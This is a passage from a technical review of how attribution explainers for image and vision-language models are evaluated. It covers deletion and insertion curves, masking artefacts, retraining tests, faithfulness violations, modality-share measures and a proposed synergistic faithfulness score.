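The poor map's deletion curve, read in reverse, is the good map's insertion curve. Deleting D, C and B leaves only A, and the probability is 0.6, the same as when A is added to an empty image. Restoring A, B, C and D in turn therefore takes the probability from 0.1 to 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, which again gives an area of 0.70. Insertion gives the same curve, reversed, as deletion from the lowest-ranked patch upwards, as long as both use the same replacement.

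*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that sharper maps did better on deletion and more spread-out maps did better on insertion. The paper argues for using deletion because its early steps stay close to the real image, whereas insertion starts from a black one. That argument is reasonable, but the paper's own explainer also does best on deletion.

A steep early drop does not always mean that an explanation is good. In the tests of *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), integrated gradients produced by far the fastest initial drop, but its curve then levelled off. The review connects this to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that mislead a network without removing what a person would call the evidence.

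### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Studies of text models often use two related scores. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, define them by the probability $f$ of the model's original answer. Let $x_{\text{top}}$ be the input with only its top-ranked features left, and $x_{\text{rest}}$ the input with those features removed:

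$$\mathrm{Comp} = f(x) - f(x_{\text{rest}}), \qquad \mathrm{Suff} = f(x) - f(x_{\text{top}})$$

A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the features it ranks as important should make the model less confident in its original answer. It should also have low sufficiency, because keeping only those features should preserve the answer. Researchers usually average each score over the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of features.

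With the good map in the four-patch example, removing A gives a comprehensiveness of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, and keeping only A gives a sufficiency of 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. For the top two patches, the scores are 0.7 and 0.1. Sufficiency is negative if the model is more confident with the retained features alone than with the whole input. Comprehensiveness can be zero for features that the model used if the other modality alone is enough for the model to reach the answer.

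### Damage or lost evidence

The main objection to all these scores is that a photograph with grey squares is unlike anything in the model's training data. The answer's probability may fall because the squares hide evidence or because the model handles such unfamiliar images poorly, and the curve looks the same in both cases.

*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) compared masking pixels in the order explainers ranked them with masking them in random order. It found that masking isolated pixels disrupts a model's predictions beyond the effect of the information removed. Gradient maps often give high scores to scattered pixels, so they may do well on deletion tests partly because of this added disruption.

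In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) measured how much the replacement for a removed patch disturbs a model. They removed patches at random and recorded how much of the original answer's probability remained on average. With the replacements that disturbed the model most, removing patches in random order scored better than following established explainers, which suggests the test was mostly measuring damage from the replacements.

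The damage also depends on how the model was trained. Blücher and colleagues compared two image classifiers with the same architecture, ResNet-50, and filled the removed patches with the average colour of the dataset. The classifier trained with many artificially altered images still recognised heavily masked photographs with confidence, but the other did not. A person therefore can't tell from looking at a masked photograph how much the masking will affect a particular model.

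Hase and colleagues think the usual form of the objection is too weak. They argue that, for a given trained model, the cause of a drop is clear, because the researcher replaced certain features and the output changed. Their concern is what determined the size of the drop. Suppose a model learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and the test replaces the word with a mask token that never appeared in the training data. Every explanation then depends on the model's output for the mask token. That output comes largely from the random starting values of the parameters and other choices made before training. The explanation therefore partly reflects those values and choices, although people expect it to reflect what the model learned.

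This argument is strongest for inputs unlike any the model saw in training. A model trained on millions of photographs has probably seen some with plain grey areas, so its response to a grey patch may be partly learned.

### The replies and their costs

The easiest response is to use several replacements and report the results for each, which requires only extra runs of the model. Hase and colleagues compared five replacements on the text models BERT and RoBERTa by removing random words and measuring how far accuracy fell. Accuracy fell least when they blocked all attention to the removed words or substituted the mask token. Replacing word vectors with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10 percentage points more.

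Filling the gaps with plausible words from a language model was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best option, which is surprising because such sentences look the most natural. Blücher and colleagues saw something similar when they filled gaps in images with pieces of other training photographs. Each piece was natural but did not fit the rest of the picture, and the model's confidence fell steeply.

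In a vision-language model, blocking attention to image tokens is easy if the weights are open, but it must be done before the image encoder mixes the patches. Words are harder to remove because LLaVA-style models have no token that means "missing", and cutting words from a question can make it nonsensical.

Another response is to retrain the model, as in a test called ROAR (Remove and Retrain). A researcher removes the pixels that a map ranks highest, trains a new model on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. The new model has seen the gaps in training, so they should no longer confuse it. But Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* that a retrained model can also learn from the gaps. Suppose the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right. If a map correctly ranks the object's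 pixels highest, removing them leaves a gap where the object was, and the new model can infer the answer from the gap's position. Accuracy stays high, so the map scores poorly even though it identified the right pixels.

Rong and colleagues showed that this happens with real data. They trained a network on only the shapes of the gaps in the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset, without any of the pixels. It reached almost 80% accuracy for one explainer's gaps, compared with 85% for a network that had the full images.

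Retraining also takes a lot of computation. Testing one explainer on CIFAR-10 took 3,903 seconds with retraining and 18 seconds without. For a second dataset of larger photographs, Rong and colleagues trained over a thousand models. A vision-language model with billions of parameters would need a new training run for each explainer and each fraction of the input removed, which is hardly feasible. The results would also describe the retrained models rather than the original.

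Hase and colleagues propose a compromise that includes masked inputs in the model's ordinary training. Each batch contains every example twice, once intact and once with random words removed. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets and almost eliminated the differences between replacements. The test then applies to the model that people use. An existing vision-language model, however, would need fine-tuning on masked images and questions, and the maps would explain the fine-tuned version.

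A further option is to fill the gaps so well that the model doesn't notice them. Rong and colleagues do this cheaply by setting each removed pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

$$x_{i,j} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{\text{4 direct}} x + \frac{1}{12}\sum_{\text{4 diagonal}} x$$

When neighbouring pixels are also missing, the method solves the equations for all of them together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't recognise the filled-in pixels by their smoothness. The whole test took 33 seconds. The method works well for scattered pixels, but an average of the surroundings is probably a less convincing substitute for a large patch.

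Diffusion models, which generate realistic images, can fill larger gaps. *IBO* (2024) uses one to replace regions of tissue in microscope images. In experiments by Blücher and colleagues, diffusion filling preserved more of the original answer's probability than any other replacement, but it took far more computation. A VQA test over thousands of questions would need a newly generated image for each step of each curve.

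Filling the removed region with realistic content can also put back what the researcher meant to remove. If someone deletes a tennis racket from a player's hand, a good diffusion model may well paint in another one. The model being explained would then give the same answer even if it had relied on the racket. The test measures what a patch adds beyond what its surroundings suggest, which is not always what the user wants to know.

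Transformers may allow a similar result with less computation. When Blücher and colleagues left the removed patches out of a vision transformer's input altogether, its outputs closely resembled those with diffusion filling. Most vision-language models also use vision transformers as image encoders, so leaving patches out before encoding is worth testing directly in those models.

### Rankings that change with the replacement

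Blücher and colleagues built 40 versions of the removal test from five replacements, four patch sizes and two ResNet-50 classifiers. They then ranked several gradient-based explainers and LRP on 100 ImageNet photographs with each version. Deleting the highest-ranked patches first produced 17 different rankings, and deleting the lowest-ranked first produced 23. Four of the set-ups show how large the differences can be:

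| Replacement | Deleted first | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces of training photographs | Highest-ranked | Integrated gradients | LRP | Plain gradients |
| Pieces of training photographs | Lowest-ranked | LRP | Plain gradients | Integrated gradients |
| Diffusion filling | Highest-ranked | LRP | Plain gradients | Integrated gradients |
| Diffusion filling | Lowest-ranked | Integrated gradients | LRP | Plain gradients |

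Integrated gradients ranks first in two rows and last in the other two, so a researcher could choose a respectable set-up that makes it look best or one that makes it look worst.

Much of the disagreement has a simple cause. If a replacement disturbs the model badly, the probability collapses whichever patches go first, and deleting the highest-ranked patches first has little room to separate good maps from bad ones. If the replacement is gentle, the probability stays high for a long time, and deleting the lowest-ranked first has little room. Let $D$ be the area when the highest-ranked patches go first, $L$ the area when the lowest-ranked go first, and $R$ the average area for random orders. Blücher and colleagues add up the two improvements over random order:

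$$(R - D) + (L - R) = L - D$$

The combined score is the area between the curves, so the random baseline cancels out. In the four-patch example, it is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. Using this score reduced the number of different rankings across the 40 set-ups to seven, and the remaining disagreements were between neighbours in the lower ranks. Achtibat and colleagues used the same score to test AttnLRP.

Rong and colleagues had reported a similar problem two years earlier. They compared eight explainers on CIFAR-10 by filling removed pixels with a fixed colour and retraining the model. Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad was the best of four related explainers when the lowest-ranked pixels were removed first, and the worst when the highest-ranked were removed first. Across all eight explainers, the correlation between the rankings from the two removal orders was −0.01. It rose to 0.61 with the neighbour-averaging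 fill and retraining, and to 0.58 with the same fill and no retraining. The new fill also made the explainer rankings with and without retraining similar, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders, so retraining added little.

Stable rankings are easier to trust, but two tests can agree because they share a flaw. Both studies used image classifiers. Testing a vision-language model also requires choosing what to put in place of removed words, and neither study shows how much that choice would affect a ranking.

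### The faithfulness violation test

Removal scores measure how strongly the top-ranked features affect the output, but not whether an explainer gets the direction of each effect right. The test in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, by Liu, Li and colleagues, checks the direction for one feature at a time. It takes the feature $x^*$ with the largest score in absolute value, removes it, and records the change in the probability of the model's original answer:

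$$\Delta C = f(x) - f(x \setminus x^*)$$

A positive $\Delta C$ means the feature supported the answer. The explanation counts as a violation if the feature's score and $\Delta C$ have opposite signs. Attention weights are always positive, so raw attention counts as a violation whenever removing its top feature makes the model more confident.

Liu and colleagues tested nine explainers on six tasks: sentiment analysis, topic classification, paraphrase detection, natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), text question answering and VQA. They averaged the results over three replacements, which were deleting the token, blocking attention to it, and substituting a mask token or, for image regions, a vector of zeros. The averages for VisualBERT and LXMERT were:

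| Explainer | Violation rate (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.468 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| Input times gradient | 0.501 | 0.090 | 0.159 |
| Partial LRP | 0.461 | 0.148 | 0.153 |
| Raw attention | 0.454 | 0.136 | 0.150 |
| Rollout | 0.434 | 0.073 | 0.190 |
| Attention times value length | 0.423 | 0.146 | 0.146 |
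| Integrated gradients | 0.419 | 0.120 | 0.139 |
| Attention times gradient, last layer | 0.287 | 0.127 | 0.145 |
| Transformer attribution | 0.265 | 0.194 | 0.123 |
| 2021 method | 0.212 | 0.318 | 0.093 |

In these two transformers, raw attention was hardly more reliable than random scores at indicating direction. Even the best explainer was wrong about its top feature in about one case in five.

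Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results of raw attention to its lack of a sign. To check this, they took the product of attention and gradient apart and used only the gradient's sign or only its absolute size:

| Score | Yelp reviews | AG News topics | VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
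| Attention × absolute gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |

Adding only a sign to a single set of attention weights cut the violation rate on VQA 2.0 from 0.40 to 0.27. The same feature still ranks highest, but the rate falls because that feature is labeled correctly more often.

But the absolute size of the gradient helped slightly more, although its scores are all positive, like attention weights, and so contain no information about direction. The rate could fall to 0.25 only because the absolute gradient ranked different features highest, and these features more often supported the answer. So raw attention can't mark a feature as counter-evidence, and it also often ranks the wrong feature first.

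Of the nine explainers, the 2021 method had the lowest violation rate, though it has no negative scores either. Integrated gradients and input times gradient give both positive and negative scores, but they did about as badly as random scores in the transformers. In simpler models with a single attention layer, integrated gradients had a violation rate of only 0.095. Liu and colleagues suspect that the number of layers explains the difference, and violations increased on two sets of reviews as they added layers.

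The usual removal scores did not reflect these violations. Raw attention had a much higher violation rate than the last layer's attention times gradient, but did slightly better on comprehensiveness (0.136 compared with 0.127). Liu and colleagues also sorted LXMERT's explanations for GQA questions by how often they violated the test. Sufficiency, comprehensiveness and two other common scores were nearly the same at every level of violation.

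Those scores can miss a wrong sign on the top-ranked feature because they remove many features together. At the 50% step, comprehensiveness removes 18 of LXMERT's 36 image regions. If the top region counts against the answer and most of the other 17 support it, the probability still falls and the map gets a good score. Liu and colleagues found that lower-ranked features often had the right sign, which hid the error at the top. Rank correlation, another of the scores they compared, ignores signs.

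The violation test counts every wrong sign equally, however small the effect. If removing a patch of sky changes the probability by 0.001, the direction of the change is probably noise, and an explainer that ranks such patches first will fail about half the time. A high violation rate may therefore mean that an explainer often picks irrelevant features, not that it mistakes counter-evidence for support. Reporting the size of $\Delta C$ along with its sign would distinguish these two cases. The test also depends on masked inputs, so the objection about damage applies to it.

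### Explainers that search for the best mask

Some explainers don't use attention or gradients. They run the model on the input under many different masks and return the mask with the best removal score. If a researcher then grades these explainers with the same score, they have an advantage that may have little to do with faithfulness.

Hase and colleagues compared explainers, limiting each to about 1,000 passes through the model. They included random search, which tries random sets of words and keeps the best one. Random search beat LIME, a popular explainer that fits a simple linear model around the input, on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. On one dataset of sentence pairs, its sufficiency was −1.5 points, compared with 20.0 for LIME and 43.8 for integrated gradients (lower is better). Random search is not based on any account of how the model works, and it won because it could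 check its guesses against the score used for grading.

Hase and colleagues accept this kind of optimisation if the model has learned to handle masked inputs. A set of words that preserves the answer is then real evidence about the model, however the researcher found it. With an ordinary model, the search can also exploit odd reactions to unfamiliar inputs. When the model was trained with masked inputs, random search's sufficiency on the same dataset worsened from −1.5 to 15.4, which suggests that much of its original success came from such reactions.

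Recent methods for vision-language models have the same problem. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds on greedy search, which starts from an empty image and repeatedly adds the region that most raises the answer's probability, so it builds a high insertion curve step by step. The paper's method, TRACE, samples masks that each keep a fixed number of regions, scores them by the answer's probability on the masked image, and samples more masks like the best ones. The best mask can serve as the explanation or as the starting point for greedy search.

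They tested these explainers on questions from POPE with Qwen2.5-VL-3B and LLaVA-1.5-7B. LLaVA-CAM and IGOS++, which both use gradients, served as comparisons:

| Explainer | Qwen insertion | Qwen deletion | LLaVA insertion | LLaVA deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.7652 | 0.7736 | 0.7563 | 0.7735 |
| IGOS++ | 0.7754 | 0.7542 | 0.7879 | 0.7594 |
| Greedy search | 0.9305 | 0.3707 | 0.9152 | 0.4841 |
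| TRACE with greedy search | 0.9353 | 0.3674 | 0.9165 | 0.4693 |

The insertion results are circular, since the search optimises the same probabilities that the insertion curve plots. The deletion results are more informative, because the main experiments did not use deletion to choose the regions. The search methods still scored much better on deletion, so removing the regions that were enough to produce the answer usually weakened it. But deletion is not a fully independent check, because it uses the same model and the same kind of masked image.

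The gradient-based explainers did badly. For LLaVA-CAM, the insertion area was slightly smaller than the deletion area in both models. If both tests used the same replacement for removed parts of the input, LLaVA-CAM ordered those parts no better than chance. However, greedy search needed about 4,000 runs of the model for each explanation, while most gradient-based explainers need one or a few.

In some of the experiments, the insertion score improved while the deletion score worsened. On the image classifier ResNet-101, starting greedy search from a TRACE mask raised the insertion area from 0.841 to 0.848 but worsened the deletion area from 0.130 to 0.142. With a version of CLIP, insertion improved from 0.668 to 0.685, and deletion worsened from 0.046 to 0.072. An improvement in only the optimised score is weak evidence that a map is more faithful.

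Gu and colleagues also used the masks to correct wrong answers on RePOPE, a version of POPE with revised labels. A single TRACE mask corrected 255 of 270 errors in Qwen and 288 of 300 in LLaVA. This could be useful in practice, but it is little evidence of why the models made those errors, because a search for a masked image that yields the right answer can succeed without finding what misled the model in the original.

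One way to treat search methods fairly is to use them as a ceiling. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) suggests comparing explainers with a random order as the lower reference and a brute-force search for the best score as the upper one. Another way is to build the explanation with one replacement and test it with a different one. Blücher and colleagues did this with Shapley values, which average a patch's effect over many combinations of the other patches. The combined score was 0.47 when the explainer and the test used the same replacement, 0.40 with the worst mismatch they tried, and 0.35 for LRP. The shared replacement therefore accounted for more than half of the lead over LRP. The occlusion result in *AnswerMap* has the same advantage, because the explainer and the test both grey out cells.

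## When image and text carry the same information

Removal tests on vision-language models usually change one modality and leave the other alone, as Chefer and colleagues did with LXMERT. The result then depends on how much the question contributes to the answer as well as on the quality of the explanation map. If the model can answer from the question alone, removing parts of the image doesn't change the answer, and every map of the image gets the same score.

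Ky and colleagues work through the extreme case of cross-modal redundancy, in which the model gives its answer a probability of 1 with both inputs or with either one alone. Because the text alone keeps the probability at 1, deleting or inserting image patches doesn't change it. The deletion area is therefore 1.0, the worst possible score, and the insertion area is also 1.0, the best possible score. An explainer that marks exactly the right patches gets the same scores as one that marks patches at random, and insertion minus deletion is 0 for both.

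Partial redundancy causes a milder form of the same problem. Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.97 with the image and 0.95 without it. If the curve stays between those two values, explainers can differ by at most 0.02. Small disturbances from blurred or grey patches can then decide the ranking.

The text can also keep an answer stable without containing any evidence for it. Lan and colleagues found that models without an image scored close to chance on POPE. A model that always answers "yes" without an image would also get half of a balanced set of yes-or-no questions right. On the questions whose correct answer is "yes", removing the image would leave its answer unchanged, and the deletion curve would be as flat as if the question had contained the answer.

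### How often one input is enough

Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, measured redundancy directly. They ran ten current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on the image and text together, the text alone and the image alone. They then checked which input alone reproduced the answer the model gave with both, whether or not that answer was correct.

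In one task, the model identifies a film's genres from its plot summary and poster. Two others come from IsoBench, which presents each mathematical problem as both text and a picture. In the first, the model decides the parity of a function (whether it is even or odd), and in the second it finds the maximum flow through a network.

| Input that reproduced the joint answer | Film genres | Function parity | Maximum flow |
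|---|---|---|---|
| Either one alone | 19.6% | 80.9% | 54.6% |
| Only the text | 25.5% | 17.9% | about 29% |
| Only the image | 16.9% | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| Neither one alone | 38.0% | 0.2% | 10.9% |

The first row corresponds to redundancy. The last is close to cross-modal synergy, in which the model needs both inputs. In the IsoBench tasks, the image and text contain the same information by design, but on the maximum flow task the models treated them as interchangeable only about half the time. Redundancy therefore depends on both the data and how well a model reads each input. Some of the matches on the parity task are probably coincidence, because it has so few possible answers.

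The film result depends partly on a strict rule that required the two sets of genres to be identical. A looser rule made little difference to a related measurement, the share of film answers that changed when Javadov and colleagues restored a missing input. The median share was 70.1% under the strict rule and 62.9% under the looser one.

Asking the models whether they needed both inputs can't replace these runs. Their responses indicated that neither input alone would have led to the same answer for 14.3% of the films, but the actual figure was 38.0%.

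These tasks all differ from ordinary VQA, where redundancy is usually one-sided. A VQA model may predict the answer from the question alone, but it can rarely do so from the photograph alone, because the answer depends on the question.

### Measuring how much a model leans on text

A simpler approach is to express each modality's influence as a percentage. Early measures used the drop in accuracy when one input was removed or replaced. Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, object that such drops miss any use of the image that leads to a wrong answer. Accuracy drops also fail when the task is to judge whether a caption fits an image. Given a photograph of a dog and a caption about a cat, a model correctly reports a mismatch. Without the photograph it still reports a mismatch, so accuracy does not drop and the image appears to have had no influence, even though the model may have compared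 the two.

Their alternative uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it. The players here are the $n$ image and text tokens. If $\mathrm{val}(S)$ is the model's output when only the tokens in the set $S$ are visible, the Shapley value of token $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \,\subseteq\, N\setminus\{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[\mathrm{val}(S\cup\{j\}) - \mathrm{val}(S)\big]$$

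where $N$ is the set of all tokens. The formula averages the effect of adding token $j$ over every order in which the tokens could appear. The number of sets doubles with each token, so Parcalabescu and Frank estimate the values from a random sample of $2n+1$ sets. They hide words with a mask token and patches by turning them black.

MM-SHAP then adds up the absolute values within each modality. The text share is

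$$\text{T-SHAP} = \frac{\Phi_T}{\Phi_T + \Phi_I}, \qquad \Phi_T = \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{text}} |\phi_j|, \quad \Phi_I = \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{image}} |\phi_j|$$

When captions matched photographs from the COCO dataset, the text share was 50.3% in CLIP, 35.5% in LXMERT, and between 56.6% and 64.1% in four versions of ALBEF, a model that joins separate encoders with cross-attention. The share can change a lot with the input. LXMERT's rose to 62.8% when the captions did not match.

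The choice of measure also affects how important each input appears. On VQA, LXMERT answered 72.5% of questions correctly with both inputs, 31% without the image and 8% without the text, which makes the text look far more important. The Perceptual Score, an earlier measure that swaps in a random image or text, was 32.5 for the image and 41.6 for the text. MM-SHAP attributed 51.5% of the contribution to the text, almost an even split. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that the accuracy differences reflect the task more than the model, because a question such as "How many...?" already reveals what kind of answer to give.

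The same two researchers later found much higher text shares in models that generate text. Parcalabescu and Frank (2025), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders Use Images and Text Equally?*, tested four models with 7 billion parameters on 100 examples from each dataset. A generated answer has several tokens, so they compute Shapley values for each output token $t$, rescale them, and average over the $T$ output tokens:

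$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \frac{\phi_j^{t}}{\sum_i |\phi_i^{t}|}$$

The rest of the calculation is as before. The text share for answers ranged from 84% to 97% on VQA, two versions of GQA, and a task of choosing the right caption for a COCO photograph.

They also asked each model to explain its answer in words. To find out whether the explanation drew on the same inputs as the answer, they used CC-SHAP, the cosine similarity between the two sets of token contributions. It is 1 if the contributions have the same pattern, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The results on VQA were:

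| Model | Text share, answer | Text share, explanation | CC-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 87% | 63% | 0.22 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 97% | 69% | −0.07 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 89% | 84% | 0.12 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 85% | 83% | 0.43 |

LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral relied much more on the image when explaining an answer than when giving it, and its CC-SHAP score was close to zero. A reader who took the explanation as an account of how the model reached its answer would overestimate the role of the image. Parcalabescu and Frank call CC-SHAP a measure of self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because similar input contributions to the answer and the explanation don't prove that the explanation describes the model's reasoning.

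A model with a text share of 97% may still have relied on the image. On the caption task, LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral had a text share of 96% and chose the right caption in all 100 examples, which would be very hard to do without using the image. The text shares are probably high partly because the text includes instructions and answer options. Hiding these can make the model's usual reply improbable whatever the image contains, so they receive large Shapley values.

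*Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations*, by Amit, Kashyap and colleagues (2025), reports text shares of only 54% to 61% on VQA. They divide the information that the model's internal vectors carry about its output into four parts: redundant information, which either modality provides; information unique to the text, $U_T$; information unique to the image, $U_I$; and synergistic information, which requires both. Their text share is $U_T/(U_T+U_I)$. It was 59% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, whereas MM-SHAP gave 87% for BakLLaVA, which has the same design with a different language model. Much of that gap probably comes from the two methods' different definitions of text share.

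Neither kind of share distinguishes redundancy from synergy. With one player per modality, Shapley values follow the same formula as the masking correction of Yuan and colleagues, which gave each modality 0.5 in both toy models. MM-SHAP therefore returns 50% both for $\min(1,u+v)$, where either input suffices, and for $uv$, which needs both. The share of Amit and colleagues leaves out redundant and synergistic information, so it is undefined when a model has only those kinds and both unique terms are zero. Their framework also estimates the redundant and synergistic parts separately, and those estimates are more useful here than the share.

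### Two removal tests that disagree

Ky and colleagues examined how redundancy affects a comparison of explainers. Their benchmark, published in May 2026, covers LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and a 2-billion-parameter InternVL model, with questions from RePOPE, CVBench and MMStar. They compared eight explainers with a random control. The three gradient methods are input times gradient, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM. The three they class as attention-based are rollout, AttnLRP and a gradient-weighted rollout from Chefer and colleagues' 2021 method. The other two are TAM and LLaVA-CAM.

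They first ran two ordinary removal tests. One heavily blurred image patches and left the question intact, and the other replaced the question's words with padding tokens and left the image intact. In each test, an explainer's score was its insertion area minus its deletion area. They then compared how the two tests ranked the explainers using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. The overall $\tau$ was −0.06, but it was 0.22 on RePOPE and 0.50 on MMStar.

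The correlation covers too few methods to support Ky and colleagues' conclusion that the two tests contradict each other because of redundancy. The reported values are consistent with a ranking of nine methods, including the random control. Nine methods form 36 pairs, so a $\tau$ of −0.06 means that the two tests put 17 pairs in the same order and 19 in the opposite order. At least 28 pairs would have to agree, for a $\tau$ of about 0.56, to reach statistical significance at the usual 5% level. Even the 0.50 on MMStar falls short, with a p-value of 0.08. Two tests that moderately agree would often produce a result like −0.06 by chance, and the difference between RePOPE and MMStar may also be due to chance.

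The disagreement may have other causes. For Qwen2.5-VL, every explainer's average image score on every dataset lay between −0.005 and 0.008, with standard deviations around 0.1, so the image ranking for that model is mostly noise. Redundancy could produce averages this close to zero. But they are just as close to zero on MMStar, whose questions are supposed to require the image, so it is also possible that the test matched patches to scores incorrectly.

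The random control also gave an odd result for LLaVA-1.5 on RePOPE, where random word orders scored −0.633. The score should be close to zero, because a random order is as likely as its reverse and so its insertion and deletion areas should be equal on average. RePOPE's questions are almost identical except for the object's name, so a "random" order that repeated from one question to the next could cause this. Whatever the cause, the word ranking for that model and dataset is hard to trust.

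### Scoring image and text together

Ky and colleagues propose a synergistic faithfulness score to avoid testing one modality at a time. Agarwal had used the term "synergistic faithfulness" in 2025 for the general requirement that an explanation should capture the predictive power of the modalities in combination. The benchmark's score measures how well an explanation meets that requirement.

The idea is to measure how much more the top-ranked patches matter when the top-ranked words are present. Let $I$ and $T$ be the full image and question, and let $I_k$ and $T_k$ be the share $k$ of patches and words that an explainer ranks highest. With all the words in place, removing the patches lowers the answer's probability by

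$$f(I,T) - f(I\setminus I_k,\,T)$$

With the top-ranked words already gone, it lowers the probability by

$$f(I,\,T\setminus T_k) - f(I\setminus I_k,\,T\setminus T_k)$$

Subtracting the second drop from the first gives an expression with four terms, one each for removing the image and text features together, only the image features, only the text features, and neither.

$$\Delta_{\text{del}}(k) = f(I\setminus I_k,\,T\setminus T_k) - f(I\setminus I_k,\,T) - f(I,\,T\setminus T_k) + f(I,T)$$

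Suppose the probabilities in these four cases are 0.3, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9. Removing the patches lowers the probability by 0.4 when the words are present and by 0.1 when they are absent, so the difference is 0.3.

The insertion version starts from a blurred image and a padded question, both written $\emptyset$, and adds the top-ranked features:

$$\Delta_{\text{ins}}(k) = f(I_k,T_k) - f(I_k,\emptyset) - f(\emptyset,T_k) + f(\emptyset,\emptyset)$$

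The final score averages the two over all values of $k$:

$$F_{\text{syn}} = \frac12\int_0^1 \big[\Delta_{\text{del}}(k) + \Delta_{\text{ins}}(k)\big]\,dk$$

At $k=1$ the top-ranked features are the whole input, so both differences have the same value for every explainer. Part of the score therefore depends only on the model and the question. This is why a random explainer does not score zero, and a score means little unless it is compared with that random control.

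### What the score does with redundant inputs

The two toy models show what the sign means. For $uv$, the four terms are 0, 0, 0 and 1, which gives +1. For $\min(1,u+v)$, removing either input leaves the output at 1 and removing both lowers it to 0:

$$0 - 1 - 1 + 1 = -1$$

The score thus separates synergy from redundancy, which MM-SHAP and integrated gradients with a (0, 0) baseline do not. But when the right features are redundant, finding them lowers the score.

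To see the effect on a ranking, suppose the image has two patches and the question two words, and in each pair one item holds all the evidence and the other is blank. One explainer ranks the evidence first in both modalities, one ranks at random, and one ranks the evidence last. Averaging over $k = 0$, ½ and 1, with straight lines between the points, gives these scores:

| Explainer | Both inputs needed ($uv$) | Either input enough ($\min(1,u+v)$) |
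|---|---|---|
| Evidence first | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| Random | 0.375 | −0.375 |
| Evidence last | 0.25 | −0.25 |

The new score ranks explainers correctly when image and text are synergistic, but reverses the ranking when they are redundant. The explainer that is always wrong then scores highest, followed by the random one and then the correct one. This reversal follows from the formula and doesn't depend on the model or on how the test hides features. Ordinary removal tests only fail to separate explainers on redundant inputs, so the new score can be more misleading there.

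When the question alone determines the answer and the image alone does not, all four-term differences are zero, so every explainer gets the same score, as in the ordinary image test. Such cases are probably more common in VQA than full redundancy.

Ky and colleagues chose their three datasets because the curators had tried to exclude questions that a model can answer from the text, which partly answers the objection. The random control's average score was positive for every model on every dataset, from 0.022 to 0.172, so synergy outweighed redundancy on average. But an average doesn't show how many individual questions had the wrong sign, and Ky and colleagues write that RePOPE's questions let models fall back on residual biases. They don't report results separately for redundant questions, although checking this would take little compute. Four runs per question (both inputs, image only,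 text only, neither) give the difference at $k=1$ without an explainer, and the comparison could leave out questions where that difference is negative or close to zero.

### The check against Shapley interactions

Ky and colleagues validated the score against the Shapley interaction index, which extends Shapley values to pairs of players. For a patch $i$ and a word $j$ it averages the four-term difference over every possible background $S$ of other visible features. With $n$ players in all,

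$$\Phi_{ij} = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\big[\mathrm{val}(S\cup\{i,j\}) - \mathrm{val}(S\cup\{i\}) - \mathrm{val}(S\cup\{j\}) + \mathrm{val}(S)\big]$$

A modern model processes around 2,000 patches and words, so an exact calculation is impossible. Ky and colleagues reduced the problem to eight players, which have only 256 possible combinations. The first player is the set of top-ranked patches, the second is the set of top-ranked words, and the other six each combine a random sixth of the remaining patches with a sixth of the remaining words.

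On 200 instances, the synergistic faithfulness score and this index had a Spearman correlation of 0.92 and a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.87. The score took 11 seconds per instance, and the index took 281 seconds.

The agreement is partly expected, because the score is part of the index. The bracket in the formula equals $\Delta_{\text{ins}}(k)$ when none of the six background groups is visible and $\Delta_{\text{del}}(k)$ when all six are. With eight players, each case has a weight of 1/7, so together they account for two sevenths of the index. The result shows that these two extreme backgrounds approximate the full average well, which makes the score a sound computational shortcut.

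The correlation between the score and the index was almost as high for the random explainer (0.90) as for input times gradient (0.92), rollout (0.92) and TAM (0.94), so it doesn't show that a high score means a faithful explainer. Both measures start from the same top-ranked features, and both are negative for redundant inputs. Because a random explainer isn't faithful, the correlation within each explainer must come from differences in how much synergy the questions involve. Tests on inputs where the true interaction is known, like those *GridVQA-X* (2026) builds, would give better evidence.

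### Results of the benchmark

The average scores over all models and datasets were:

| Explainer | Score | Standard deviation | Lead over random |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.102 | 0.13 | 0.029 |
| Rollout | 0.101 | 0.14 | 0.028 |
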